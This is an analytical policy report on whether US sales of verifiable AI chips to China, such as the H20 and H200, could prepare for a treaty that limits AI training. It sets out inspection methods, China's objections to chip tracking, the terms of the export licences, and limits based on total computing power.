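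The case for off-chip verification is stronger for a treaty like the MIRI draft, because inspectors would need a way to check older and Chinese-made chips anyway. Off-chip equipment that worked on those would probably work on American chips too. Verified chips would then provide a second check on part of the stock, which would be useful but not essential.

The United States could also sell chips on the condition that buyers accept sensors and visiting inspectors, instead of requiring functions inside the chip. Chinese operators would gain practice with methods that also apply to Huawei's chips, though Beijing could see foreign inspectors as an intrusion.

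### The chips nobody has declared

The methods described so far check chips whose location inspectors know. Koopmanschap and Barten consider finding the other chips the part of verification most likely to fail. How well inspectors could find them depends on the size of the site. Sites with about 10,000 H100s or more are mostly detectable from public information and satellite images when nobody is trying to hide them, but smaller sites are much harder to detect. If a state tries to hide its sites, inspectors cannot rule out that it has one with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s, although a site near the upper end of that range would be difficult to conceal.

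A site with 10,000 H100s would be a serious gap in the MIRI draft, which calculates that those chips could reach the 10^24 limit in little more than a day. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10,000 figure comes from a single study using open sources, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

Better training methods would make the problem worse. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a project that needs 10,000 chips now would need about 1,100 in two years and about 120 in four. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research on training methods, but earlier chip sales would not help with that.

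Sales could help a little with the search. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has traced more than three-quarters of the world's leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but has identified the facilities housing just 15% of the total. Conditional sales would give officials the owner and location of each chip sold. If a chip later stopped responding to location checks, officials would know something was wrong, though not where the chip had gone.

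Legal sales might reduce demand for smuggled chips, but they would not reveal chips that had already reached China by other routes. Scher and colleagues think that smugglers had probably brought in between 100,000 and 1 million H100s by late 2025.

Baker and colleagues explain that a government that wants to cheat will choose the method inspectors are least likely to detect, so a verification system is roughly as good as its weakest check. If using hidden chips is the easiest way to cheat, more reliable evidence from verified chips does little to deter it.

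### How quickly verified chips disappear

The installed base of verified chips would also shrink as a share of China's chips unless sales kept up. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that chips last four years, that the number added in China doubles every year, and that verified chips make up a fifth of the additions in any year when American firms sell them.

For every chip added three years ago, two were added two years ago, four last year and eight this year, or 15 in all. The table compares a sales programme that has run for the two latest years with one that ran for a single year, three years ago.

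| Year added | Share of chips in use | Verified chips, sales in the two latest years | Verified chips, sales only three years ago |
|---|---|---|---|
| This year | 8/15 | 8/75 | 0 |
| Last year | 4/15 | 4/75 | 0 |
| Two years ago | 2/15 | 0 | 0 |
| Three years ago | 1/15 | 0 | 1/75 |
| Total | 1 | 12/75, or 16% | 1/75, or about 1.3% |

Even the recent programme leaves 84% of the chips without built-in verification. If its sales then stopped, the verified share would fall to 8% after one year, 4% after two, 1.3% after three and zero after four.

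Growth in additions affects this share more than how long chips last. If chips lasted six years and additions still doubled, a single year of sales would again make up about 1.3% of the stock three years later. If additions stayed constant and chips lasted four years, the figure would be 5%. Newer chips are also faster, so the verified share of computing power would be smaller than the share of chips. The real figures depend on how many chips, such as Nvidia's H200, American firms deliver.

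Scher and colleagues worry less about trade in chips than about trade in the machines that make them, partly because chips last only a few years. That short life also limits how many chips from earlier sales would still be in use when a treaty takes effect, so the hardware argument for early sales works only if sales continue until then.

Sales records can remain useful after the chips stop working. The draft counts broken and retired chips as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction, so a list of chips sold five years earlier would still show what China had to account for. Procedures for keeping inventories, reporting transfers and receiving inspectors would apply to new chips as well as old ones. If sales stopped, these procedures would remain in place only if operators kept using them, perhaps under domestic rules.

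### How close an agreement is

The two governments now discuss AI regularly, but they have not announced talks on training limits or inspections. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that at a Beijing summit in May 2026 they agreed to hold a new round of AI safety talks. In September they set up a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. According to the announcements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House called the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using President Trump's preferred term for AI, and the Chinese government called it the AI Dialogue. The next exchange was due in November.

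Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without defining it. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

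Chip sales remained in dispute. BigGo Finance noted that Washington had tightened its limits on AI chip exports to China just before the meeting. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) also listed chips and export controls among the main disagreements. If the restrictions stay, China may have few verified chips by the time a treaty takes effect.

China's official language on AI risk has become stronger. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that leading models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. The essay helps Chinese officials argue for limits, though it is not a negotiating position.

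A worldwide agreement looks less likely than a bilateral one. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Four days earlier in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, and Xi urged the US and China to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

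Scher and colleagues sketch a path to their treaty that starts with a joint declaration ruling out certain uses of AI, along with early research on verification. The next step is secure channels between officials and confidential yearly disclosures, including the locations of data centres. The two governments negotiate limits and test ways of checking them only after that. By early December 2026, the US and China had agreed on a channel and on a principle for military AI. The September announcements covered exchanges of views and incidents, but not disclosures about data centres.

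A serious incident, as in the flexHEG scenario, could speed this up. Baker and colleagues note that the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 both led to fairly quick international cooperation. If a treaty followed within a year or two, chips sold now could still be a noticeable part of China's stock. If the treaty took effect in 2030, and chips lasted four years as in the example, every chip sold in 2026 would already be out of use.

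## The H20 chip and China's objection to built-in tracking

Verified chips can help prepare for a treaty only if Chinese buyers accept them. In July 2025 the Chinese government publicly objected to tracking in Nvidia's H20, an American AI chip, although no American rule required the chip to have any. This is only indirect evidence of how Beijing might respond to a conditional sale, because nobody had offered the H20 as a verified chip.

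### From the April block to the July summons

Nvidia designed the H20 to sell in China within American export limits. On 9 April 2025 the US government told the company that it now needed a licence to sell the chip there. According to Nvidia's securities filing that month, the government's stated reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia reported $4.6 billion in H20 sales for the quarter and a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use.

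In May, members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location verification for export-controlled AI chips. Washington reversed its block on H20 sales in mid-July, when Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television on 15 July that the aim was to sell China enough chips that its developers would "get addicted to the American technology stack", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *China tells tech giants to halt Nvidia H20 orders*.

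Chinese regulators found Lutnick's remarks insulting and pushed harder for homegrown chips, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips*. Within a week of the remarks, companies including ByteDance and Alibaba received the first instructions to halt new H20 orders, Notebookcheck reports, citing people familiar with the matter.

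China's Ministry of State Security then warned in a notice of 21 July that foreign chips, devices and software might contain backdoors, which are hidden ways for an outsider to enter or control a system (quoted in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, 2025). The ministry suggested domestic chips for sensitive posts. In its AI Action Plan that week, the White House recommended exploring location verification to keep advanced chips out of "countries of concern".

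On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged vulnerabilities and backdoors in the H20 and to submit supporting material.

### What the regulator cited

The announcement, which Geopolitechs translates, gave three reasons. It said that serious security problems had recently come to light in Nvidia's chips, but did not specify any. It also said that American lawmakers had called for exported advanced chips to include tracking, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were already mature.

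The regulator therefore pointed to American proposals, although it named no bill or lawmaker. The same day, state broadcaster CGTN's *Nvidia summoned by China's cyberspace watchdog over security risks* (2025) mentioned Senator Tom Cotton's bill and a remark by Representative Bill Foster, a former particle physicist, that much of the tracking technology was already built into Nvidia's chips.

None of the three grounds is a finding about the H20. A lawmaker's proposal concerns future chips, and a technology can be mature without being built into the H20. Some readers still took the announcement as a finding about the chip. Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025), for example, reported that the regulator had said the H20 had a backdoor vulnerability because tracking and shutdown technologies were built into it.

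The fear of remote shutdown had some basis in the American debate. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which opposes the Chip Security Act, points out that the Senate version told officials to study ways to modify the functions of illicitly acquired chips. Supporters reply, in CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, that the bill's text rules out reading it as requiring a kill switch. An official in Beijing might give the planned study more weight than the disclaimer, since Congress could pass a stricter law later.

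The summons was a mild legal step. According to Geopolitechs, it was not a penalty, and any fine for the company would probably have been at most 500,000 yuan (about $70,000). A formal cybersecurity review would have been far more serious. After the American memory-chip maker Micron failed one in May 2023, some Chinese operators of critical infrastructure had to remove its products.

### Nvidia's denial and the missing proof

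Nvidia replied the same evening that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely. It expanded on this on 5 August in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which called built-in kill switches a gift to hackers. Its main example was the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency promoted in 1993. The chip gave the government a way to read users' messages, and researchers found serious flaws in it.

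The denial was compatible with some kinds of verification. Nvidia distinguished controls wired into a chip from optional software that the user controls, and a location check could be software of that kind. Transformer notes that timing a chip's replies requires neither a backdoor nor a kill switch. It also cites James Petrie, who co-wrote the flexHEG reports and found in Nvidia's documentation that the company's processors already contain the key needed for such a check. A chip can therefore contain the parts for location verification without being tracked.

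Nvidia could vouch only for the chips it had already made. On the day Nvidia published its blog post, Bloomberg's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025) reported that a senior American official had confirmed discussions about software or physical changes to make chips easier to locate.

Chinese commentators responded by describing what an attacker could build. Yuyuantiantan's *How the United States Installs 'Backdoors' in Chips* (2025), published by an outlet linked to the state broadcaster, described a hypothetical circuit in the H20's power management that would shut the chip down after 500 hours of use. It also described start-up code that would check the chip's location and not run in the wrong place. The article did not report that anyone had found either feature.

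The nationalist newspaper *Global Times* asked Chinese security specialists about the denial. Its article, *警惕!芯片安装“后门”,招数不少* ("Beware! There are many ways to install 'backdoors' in chips"; Ma and Wu, 2025), quotes Liu Xinran, a researcher at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications. Liu said most of the H20's design was secret and its key drivers and firmware were closed, so nobody could quickly check Nvidia's claim by taking the chip apart. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, added that American intelligence agencies might plant a backdoor without the manufacturer's knowledge.

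If Zhou is right, even an honest denial proves little. Nvidia's post included no design files or firmware for Chinese engineers to inspect, and neither Chinese article gave test results from an H20. Both articles also cited Nvidia's own example, the Clipper chip, as proof that Washington had sought a backdoor in chips before.

### How Beijing discouraged purchases

The day after the summons, a commentary titled "Nvidia, how can I trust you?" demanded "convincing security proofs", according to Reuters' *China state media says Nvidia must provide 'security proofs' to regain trust*. Many outlets attributed it to the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, but the China Media Project points out that it never appeared in print. One of the paper's commentators posted it on the messaging app WeChat, in a chatty style that the paper does not use for the leadership's settled views.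 The government could press Nvidia this way without committing itself to a position.

Bloomberg's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported on 12 August that authorities had also spent several weeks sending companies notices against using the H20. The notices discouraged use most strongly for government and national security work, by state enterprises and private companies alike. Tencent announced that month that it had enough chips and no plans to buy H20s, according to a summary in ETO's *NVIDIA's H20s under scrutiny* (2025).

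The US government started granting H20 licences in August, but Nvidia earned only about $60 million under them, according to *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* in its February 2026 annual report. That is about 1.3% of what the chip earned in the quarter before the block. Sales were low partly because of Chinese pressure, but also because the licences covered only certain products and customers and American officials expected at least 15% of the revenue.

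This could limit how many verified chips early sales put into use. If suspicion of tracking can help keep buyers away from a chip with no known tracker, a chip openly sold with a tracker could attract even fewer.

### A real objection or a useful one

On one reading, merely proposing a mandate made verification look hostile, and enacting one would harm later treaty talks. The regulator's announcement supports this reading. So does Nvidia's quarterly filing of May 2026, in which the company said that American legislative proposals led China's government to question the H20 publicly, which discouraged customers. However, Nvidia opposes such bills, so it has a reason to blame them. The notices' emphasis on government and security work is also consistent with a real fear of foreign control.

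More worrying for supporters of early sales, Yuyuantiantan's article drew on one of their main sources, CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips*, which suggested softer licensing for some Chinese customers. The article described this as a reward for installing backdoors and said it made Washington's decision to allow H20 sales look suspicious. There is no sign that the H20 licences were connected to the CNAS proposal, but the article shows that a Chinese commentator can treat the offer of a conditional sale as evidence against the chip.

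The other reading is that Beijing used the issue to promote Chinese chips or gain bargaining power, so its objection is weak evidence of how it would view a mechanism both governments had agreed to. The order of events supports this reading. If Notebookcheck's dates are right, officials told companies to stop ordering before the summons, in reaction to Lutnick's remarks. The bill was already public by then and could have contributed, but the White House plan had probably not yet appeared.

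Beijing also had complaints about the H20 that did not concern tracking. Yuyuantiantan called the chip outdated, with about 20% of the H100's computing power, and wasteful, since its calculated efficiency of 0.37 trillion operations per second per watt fell short of a Chinese energy-saving standard of 0.5. In September 2025, antitrust regulators preliminarily found that Nvidia had treated Chinese customers unfairly by selling them degraded chips to comply with American rules. The Micron case also suggests that Beijing's objections to American chips go beyond tracking, because Beijing restricted that American chip firm on security grounds two years before the Chip Security Act.

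Chinese industry stood to gain. A *China Daily* article, republished by Asia News Network as *Demand for Nvidia’s H20 chip lacklustre in China* (2025), described weak demand for the H20 as an opening for Chinese chip designers. As for bargaining, Chen (2025) notes in *For Nvidia* that the summons came only days after trade talks between the two governments in Stockholm. The Micron review had led to direct talks between senior American politicians and the Chinese government, so Chinese officials knew that pressuring a chip company could get Washington's attention.

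The second reading probably explains the drop in purchases better, since Beijing had reasons to discourage the H20 with or without a tracking bill. The first explains why the regulator chose this argument, since American lawmakers and experts had supplied a security case that it could repeat. Even if officials used the argument mainly for convenience, it could constrain them later, because they would have to explain why a treaty's version of tracking is different from the one they told Chinese companies was a backdoor.

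Future events could help to tell the readings apart.

| Event | If tracking is the main objection | If Chinese chips or bargaining matter more |
|---|---|---|
| Congress abandons location mandates | Pressure on buyers eases | Pressure continues |
| Nvidia lets Chinese experts inspect its firmware | The regulator sets a test and withdraws its warning if the chip passes | Officials find other grounds, such as energy use |
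| Washington makes a trade concession but keeps the tracking proposals | The warnings continue | The warnings fade |
| Chinese factories fall short of demand | The warnings continue | Officials quietly allow more imports |

Records of what officials told companies in private would be even stronger evidence. The security concern would look more sincere if officials discussed American tracking proposals in detail in the notices before 31 July, and like a pretext if they mainly set targets for buying Chinese chips. Neither finding would show how Beijing would treat a mechanism under shared control. To learn that, American negotiators would have to offer one, perhaps in the AI dialogue the two governments set up in September 2026.

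### The Chinese position in 2026

China continued to discourage purchases of Nvidia's chips after the dispute over the H20 had ended. In a May 2026 filing, Nvidia said that the Chinese government had encouraged customers to buy from Chinese competitors and discouraged them from buying, importing or using Nvidia's data-centre products, even those designed for China. The company described itself as effectively shut out of the Chinese market for data-centre computing. It had earned nothing under new licences to sell the more powerful H200 there, and did not know whether China would allow any imports of the chip.

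Energy rules may become another barrier. Nvidia's filing mentions a Chinese action plan that endorses standards for computing performance per watt and per unit of memory bandwidth in new and renovated data centres. Nvidia warns that officials could apply or change the plan in ways that prevent the company from designing a compliant product. Under the second reading, we would expect China to use substitute grounds like this, though it also has ordinary reasons to save electricity.

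Nvidia said in May that it would answer any follow-up questions about the alleged vulnerabilities, but did not say that the regulator had cleared the chip. Even so, Xi Jinping's call for coordination on AI safety in Shenzhen suggests that Beijing can reject American control of chips while supporting some joint limits on AI.

### Terms that might answer the objections

The Chinese critics of the H20 were discussing hardware under American control. Liu, Zhou and Yuyuantiantan did not say what they would accept in a treaty, but their objections suggest some minimum terms.

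Liu's complaint about secret designs and closed firmware implies that Chinese engineers would need access to both. Zhou's main concern was software updates. He said drivers for AI chips are complex and change often, so users can rarely check every update, and an attacker could hide a backdoor in one. A treaty could require both governments to approve each update and give China time to examine it. Zhou's suspicion that spies can alter a product without its maker's knowledge would be harder to address. That would require something like the joint factory monitoring and random sampling of finished devices described in the flexHEG reports.

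The flexHEG design itself might alarm Zhou. His example of a possible backdoor was a small second processor, with its own operating system, that a manufacturer had added to control and monitor the main one. FlexHEG's guarantee processor would do much the same job. A Chinese government that shared his view might insist on the version with one guarantee processor from each side.

Yuyuantiantan's list of American methods of control includes timing a chip's replies to known servers, recording its training tasks, and restricting its use in large clusters. An agreement to limit training might depend on the last two, but the article describes them as ways to make users obey American rules. It also quotes a security expert who urges other countries to build hardware and software that they control. On that view, China might find the same functions easier to accept in a Huawei chip, with Chinese-made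 firmware and a joint body receiving the results. The United States would then have to ask for the kind of proof that Beijing demanded from Nvidia.

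## The H200 licences and how many chips reached China

While Beijing was still discouraging purchases of the H20, Washington offered China a much better chip. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that American firms could sell Nvidia's H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X to China if the US government received a 25% fee, according to the legal publisher JD Supra. The sales came with conditions, making them the closest real trial of conditional sales to a rival.

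The H200 dates from March 2024 and belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, which came before Blackwell. *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary by Phillips-Robins (2025), rated it about 30% more powerful than Huawei's best chip. Huawei did not expect to match it until late 2027. The H20 had about a sixth of the H200's power, according to an estimate cited in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo by Tang and Tran (2026) for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST).

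### What the January rule checks

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the decision into effect on 15 January 2026. Until then, it had presumed it would refuse a licence to export such a chip to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review, provided that the exporter makes nine certifications. The table below groups them by subject.

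| Subject | Before shipment | After delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | An American laboratory tests a sample from every shipment | No further check |
| Volume | The exporter shows that China's total is at most half of American sales of the same chip | No further check |
| American supply | The exporter certifies that American customers will not have to wait | No further check |
| Military use | The exporter confirms that the chips are not for military or weapons work | BIS may check |
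| Remote users | The exporter lists them and describes how the buyer screens customers | The buyer must keep out prohibited users, and BIS may check |
| Trained models | If the buyer rents out computing, the exporter verifies that it will not pass models to undisclosed users | The buyer must keep to this, and BIS may check |
| Physical security | The exporter describes the buyer's arrangements | BIS may check |

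None of the nine certifications requires on-chip verification, and none requires a location check of any kind.

The laboratory test is the most concrete check. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, test the chips there and have no financial stake in the deal. It chooses its own sample and confirms that the chips' speed and memory do not exceed what the licence application stated. This stops an exporter from sending a better chip than BIS approved, but it produces no evidence about where the chip goes or what it computes. For Beijing, the test also means that Americans handle every shipment before it reaches China, with no Chinese representative present.

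After delivery, the rule relies mainly on promises. BIS pledges to "routinely confirm the accuracy" of relevant certifications by any method it thinks appropriate, but the rule sets no inspection schedule and makes no arrangement for entering Chinese data centres. Tang and Tran expect the terms to be hard to audit in China, where buyers can redirect chips and shell companies can hide the real owner. Phillips-Robins also expected Washington to struggle to stop chips changing hands there.

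EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Northwestern Polytechnical University, which is on the US government's trade blacklist, named a supplier for two H200 cards. The notice did not confirm delivery or identify where the cards came from, so it is not evidence that a licensed buyer resold them, but the rule gives BIS no easy way to find out whether one did.

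An H200 sold on these terms is therefore not a verified chip. Nvidia has software that can report which country a chip is in, but it appears to work only on Blackwell chips, according to Tang and Tran.

The term on trained models comes closest to what a treaty would need. Unless BIS agrees, a buyer that rents out its H200s may not give undisclosed users the weights (a model's learned numbers) of any model trained on those chips. To comply, the buyer would have to record which models it had trained on which chips. Inspectors enforcing a limit on training would want the same records, although the rule does not require the buyer to show them to anyone.

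### From American approval to Chinese customs

By May 2026, the US government had approved H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. But on 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of BIS, told a House committee that Nvidia had shipped "very few" H200s to mainland China and Hong Kong. He called the quantity "trivial", as Quaggin reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026).

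Besides American approval, the chips needed Chinese import permits, which Beijing grants case by case, as James reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). In July the technology publication The Information reported that Chinese officials had told companies they could buy limited quantities for training models. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips, and officials wanted firms to favour Chinese processors for running finished models.

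A month later, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Reuters in *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). Washington had cleared each company to buy up to 100,000. Beijing wanted the companies to keep the rest outside the mainland to protect demand for Chinese chips, and regulators told them they could ship the chips to Hong Kong.

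The two governments' rules left few other places to put the chips. BIS reviews applications case by case only for users located in China or Macau, and it still presumes it will refuse exports to Chinese companies' sites elsewhere. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, but it lies outside the mainland's customs border. A company trying to satisfy both governments therefore had to use Hong Kong or perhaps Macau. Hong Kong lacks the electricity to run so many chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

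This may explain why so many chips ended up in storage. By early November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, two people told Reuters (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, AsiaOne, 2026). By then, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each, and intermediaries had brought in small quantities by indirect routes, but Beijing had still not approved large-scale imports.

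On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China, after selling $2.4 billion of them there in the quarter to 25 October. Kress did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales for months, had resigned as chief executive the week before the announcement. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips to China* (2026) described Nvidia's Chinese business as under heightened scrutiny.

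Nvidia's forecast for the current quarter includes no such sales, but that alone is weak evidence that shipments have stopped. In August, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (Stan, 2026) reported that the company expected no data-centre revenue from China, and $2.4 billion of sales followed. Kress's statement that shipments had stopped is better evidence.

### What each figure counts

The $2.4 billion does not fit either reported chip count. It works out to $120,000 per chip for 20,000 chips and $4,000 per chip for 600,000, and Nvidia's actual price was almost certainly between the two.

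Resale prices allow a rough estimate of how many chips Nvidia sold. In late October, a seller in mainland China was asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. The earlier price was around 250,000 yuan, or roughly $38,000, per chip. At that price, Nvidia's revenue would cover about 63,000 chips. Nvidia probably charged less, because the server price includes other parts and the reseller's profit. At $25,000 per chip, the revenue would cover 96,000 chips.

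Nvidia's licensed sales in that quarter therefore cannot account for the whole Hong Kong stock. Kessler's testimony covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland, which makes the stock harder to explain. Either most of the 600,000 chips arrived after mid-July and Nvidia had not yet recorded them as sales, or they came by other routes, or Reuters' sources overestimated the number.

| H200 chips | What the figure counts | Share of 2 million |
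|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | Deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent by mid-August | 1% |
| 60,000 to 100,000 | Chips that Nvidia's $2.4 billion might have paid for | 3% to 5% |
| Fewer than 200,000 | Total imports that Beijing might approve | Under 10% |
| 600,000 | Chips in storage in Hong Kong in early November | 30% |
| Just under 1 million | Sales the American rule would allow, by an estimate Tang and Tran cite | About 50% |
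| 2 million | Sales the rule could allow, according to Phillips-Robins and Tan | 100% |

More than 20,000 chips had probably reached the mainland by November, because several companies had received deliveries. If five companies had received 10,000 each, the total would be 50,000, or 2.5% of the number Phillips-Robins and Tan say the rule could allow.

The last two rows differ because China's limit depends on how many H200s American customers have bought. The limit for any one type of chip is half the number sold in the United States since the chip's launch, so a limit of 1 million implies American sales of 2 million, and a limit of 2 million implies sales of 4 million. Chips that American owners have since retired still count towards the sales total, and Tang and Tran note that American data centres are already retiring H200s.

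Comparing the deliveries with all the AI chips in China is harder. Phillips-Robins and Tan consider China's total computing power difficult to establish. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count that attributes 1.12 million leading chips to China without naming their owners. The 20,000 delivered chips equal about 1.8% of that count, which covers only part of the national stock.

The 20,000 H200s equal 10% of the 200,000 AI chips that the Trump administration estimated Huawei could make in 2025, and 2.5% of the research firm SemiAnalysis's estimate of about 800,000. Both estimates cover only one manufacturer's output for one year. Smugglers had probably brought in at least five times as many H100s as the 20,000 H200s by late 2025, if the lowest figure in the MIRI draft is right.

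### Whether sales keep Chinese firms on American hardware

A lasting install base depends on repeat purchases, and the Trump administration argues that sales will secure that loyalty. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement of the January rule, Kessler predicted that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes Trump emphasising the benefits at home, including American jobs.

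According to Phillips-Robins, officials expect that if Chinese companies buy from Nvidia, Chinese chipmakers will lose revenue and the customer feedback they need to improve their products. Tang and Tran add that a company may find it costly to switch later if it builds its systems around foreign chips.

Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s by April 2026, and the tripling of resale prices suggests that demand far exceeds supply. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined list price of over $35 billion. These cards are less powerful and comply with American export limits. If Beijing lets them in, Nvidia could keep a large Chinese customer base without the H200, but the cards would not add to the number of verified chips unless Washington attached new terms.

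Tang and Tran conclude that H200 sales do not appear to be changing China's drive to replace American chips. They cite reports that Beijing has approved some imports only if the buyer also purchases Chinese chips, under a "70:30" ratio. Officials have also reportedly cautioned firms against buying foreign chips unless strictly necessary. Tang and Tran expect the H200 to be a stopgap while Chinese factories expand. If the ratio means seven Chinese chips for every three imported ones, verified imports could make up at most 30% of the purchases it covers.

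Even David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser and a senior supporter of exports, had doubts early on. Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, cites a Bloomberg headline in which Sacks described China as "rejecting" the H200 and outfoxing American strategy.

Events since February favour Tang and Tran's view. Chinese companies would probably buy far more H200s if they could, but Beijing decides how many enter the country, and it has put domestic chipmakers first. Private demand cannot sustain an install base while Beijing rations imports. Companies still have a reason to press for more permits, and Beijing might grant them if Chinese factories cannot meet demand.

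Verification could reduce sales. Tang and Tran warn that strict screening and compliance terms raise counterintelligence concerns in the buyer's country and give it more reason to rely on its own chips. Extra monitoring can therefore shorten how long American firms have influence over Chinese AI.

Beijing prefers to use imported chips for training models, which could partly make up for the small number of H200s. Training is the work a treaty is most likely to limit, so verified H200s would help inspectors check a company that intended to comply. A company or government that wanted to cheat could still move the forbidden training to Huawei chips.

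Chinese firms can use American chips without importing them by renting computing from data centres abroad, so American rules on renting may also affect demand. Since 19 November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The aim is to stop firms using remote access to get around limits on physical exports, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

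Tang and Tran had predicted that if remote access became harder while older chips stayed on sale, some firms would try to own more hardware, possibly by buying from smugglers. The new rule could therefore increase demand for H200s in China, but it took effect two days after Nvidia announced that it had stopped supplying them.

### Limits based on total computing power

Phillips-Robins argued in December 2025 that the number of chips sold would matter far more than which chip model was sold. A couple of hundred thousand H200s would probably leave the United States with a large lead, partly because many would replace chips that Chinese firms would otherwise have smuggled in or used remotely. But the Institute for Progress estimated that China would buy more than 2 million in a year without a limit. Those purchases would cut the ratio of American to Chinese installed computing power from more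 than 10 to between 1.2 and 5.

Phillips-Robins thought Washington might release the chips slowly, as it had in the Gulf. After Trump promised Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates millions of processors in May 2025, the Commerce Department took six months to approve the first 35,000. H200 deliveries to China were also slow, but mainly because Beijing withheld permits. The American limit was looser than Beijing's. If it allowed 2 million sales, that was about as many chips as the Institute for Progress expected China to buy without any limit.

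Phillips-Robins and Tan proposed two tighter limits in April 2026. Under the first, American firms could sell only chips that performed no better than those China already made in commercial quantities. The H200 would fail this test because it has about 32% more processing power and 50% more memory bandwidth than Huawei's 910C. The second would cap the number of chips sold so that the United States kept around eight or nine times China's total computing power. Phillips-Robins and Tan estimate that the current ratio is between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1.

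Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, wants a minimum American lead of 10 to 1. Washington would stop sales whenever the lead fell below that level and could resume them once it recovered.

Any such limit also restricts how large the verified install base can become. Suppose the United States now has R times China's computing power and allows sales until the ratio falls to r. If nothing else changes, the new chips can make up at most this share of China's total:

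share = 1 − r / R.

| Current American lead | Limit of 8 to 1 | Limit of 9 to 1 | Limit of 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 to 1 | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| 12 to 1 | 33% | 25% | 17% |

In all of these cases, at least two-thirds of China's computing power would lack built-in verification even if every exported chip had it. The limit would allow more sales as the United States added chips of its own, and fewer as Chinese factories produced more.

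Officials would need good estimates to apply the limit. Phillips-Robins and Tan say analysts would have to estimate factors including China's existing stock, factory output, legal imports, smuggling and the lifespan of chips. Moolenaar suggests a yearly estimate from the intelligence agencies, but Phillips-Robins and Tan doubt that the agencies are equipped for this kind of commercial work. A wrong estimate could lead officials to approve or block a full year of orders by mistake, and any chips sold would remain in use long afterwards.

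A treaty like the MIRI draft would require much of the same information. Verified chips could help officials apply the limit by showing how many exported chips were still working, and they would gain practice counting China's chips. But the United States would make its own estimate, partly from secret intelligence, while a treaty would need a register that both governments accepted.

### How little the licences added to a verified install base

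The H200 licences did nothing to meet the first of the four conditions, a large enough stock of verified chips when treaty talks begin, because none of their terms made the chips verifiable. Even if they had, the number of verified chips would have been small.

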